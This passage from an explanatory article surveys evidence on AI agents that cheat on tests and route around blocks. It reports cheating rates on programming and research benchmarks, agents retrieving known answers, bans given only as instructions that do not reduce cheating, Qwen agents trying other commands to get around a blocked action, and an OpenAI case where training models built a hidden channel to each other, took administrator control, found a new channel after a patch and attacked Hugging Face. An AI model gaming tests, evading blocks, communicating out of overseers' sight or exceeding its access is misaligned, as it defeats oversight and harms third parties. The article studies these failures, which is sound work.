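Yudelson and Ivanov also tried adding an instruction, partway through training, never to cheat under any circumstances, while continuing to reward cheating. The cheating rate dropped briefly and then recovered, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the instruction. The models don't seem to have looked for a nearest unblocked strategy, which here would be an exploit that the wording left out. Such a strategy is useful only to an agent that still treats the instruction as binding, and training taught these models to ignore the ban.

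### Agents that run into a block

Rogero's survey collects results from more recent agents, many of which search further. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of a set of programming tasks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had another model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard programming benchmark. In 63 per cent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Anthropic found 18 runs in which Opus 4.6, while taking a test of web research, worked out which test it was and tried to recover the answers, succeeding in two of them.

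These figures measure cheating in general, so they don't show how likely an agent is to go around a block. Rogero also reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as an exception, while results on the SpecBench benchmark showed the opposite.

In 2025, METR tested bans that consisted only of an instruction. The cheating rate was 80 per cent with the original prompt and 80 per cent when the prompt asked the model not to cheat. It was 70 per cent when the prompt asked the model not to "reward hack", and 95 per cent when it asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. As with Kimi and GPT-OSS, an agent that ignores a ban does not need to find a substitute for the banned behaviour.

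Technical blocks are harder to ignore. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Rogero doesn't say how often this happened.

The most serious case happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this in early July, when the system crashed. The company revoked the models' access, patched the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

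The new channel served the same purpose as the old one and ran through the same system, so it fits the nearest unblocked strategy argument closely. It is less clear whether the models searched for another channel as soon as they lost the first, or whether training, which continued after the patch, reinforced a channel that a few rollouts had found by chance. Running a copy of the models from just before the patch in the patched system, with its weights frozen, could help distinguish these explanations. If the copy found the new channel, the models could have found it without further training.
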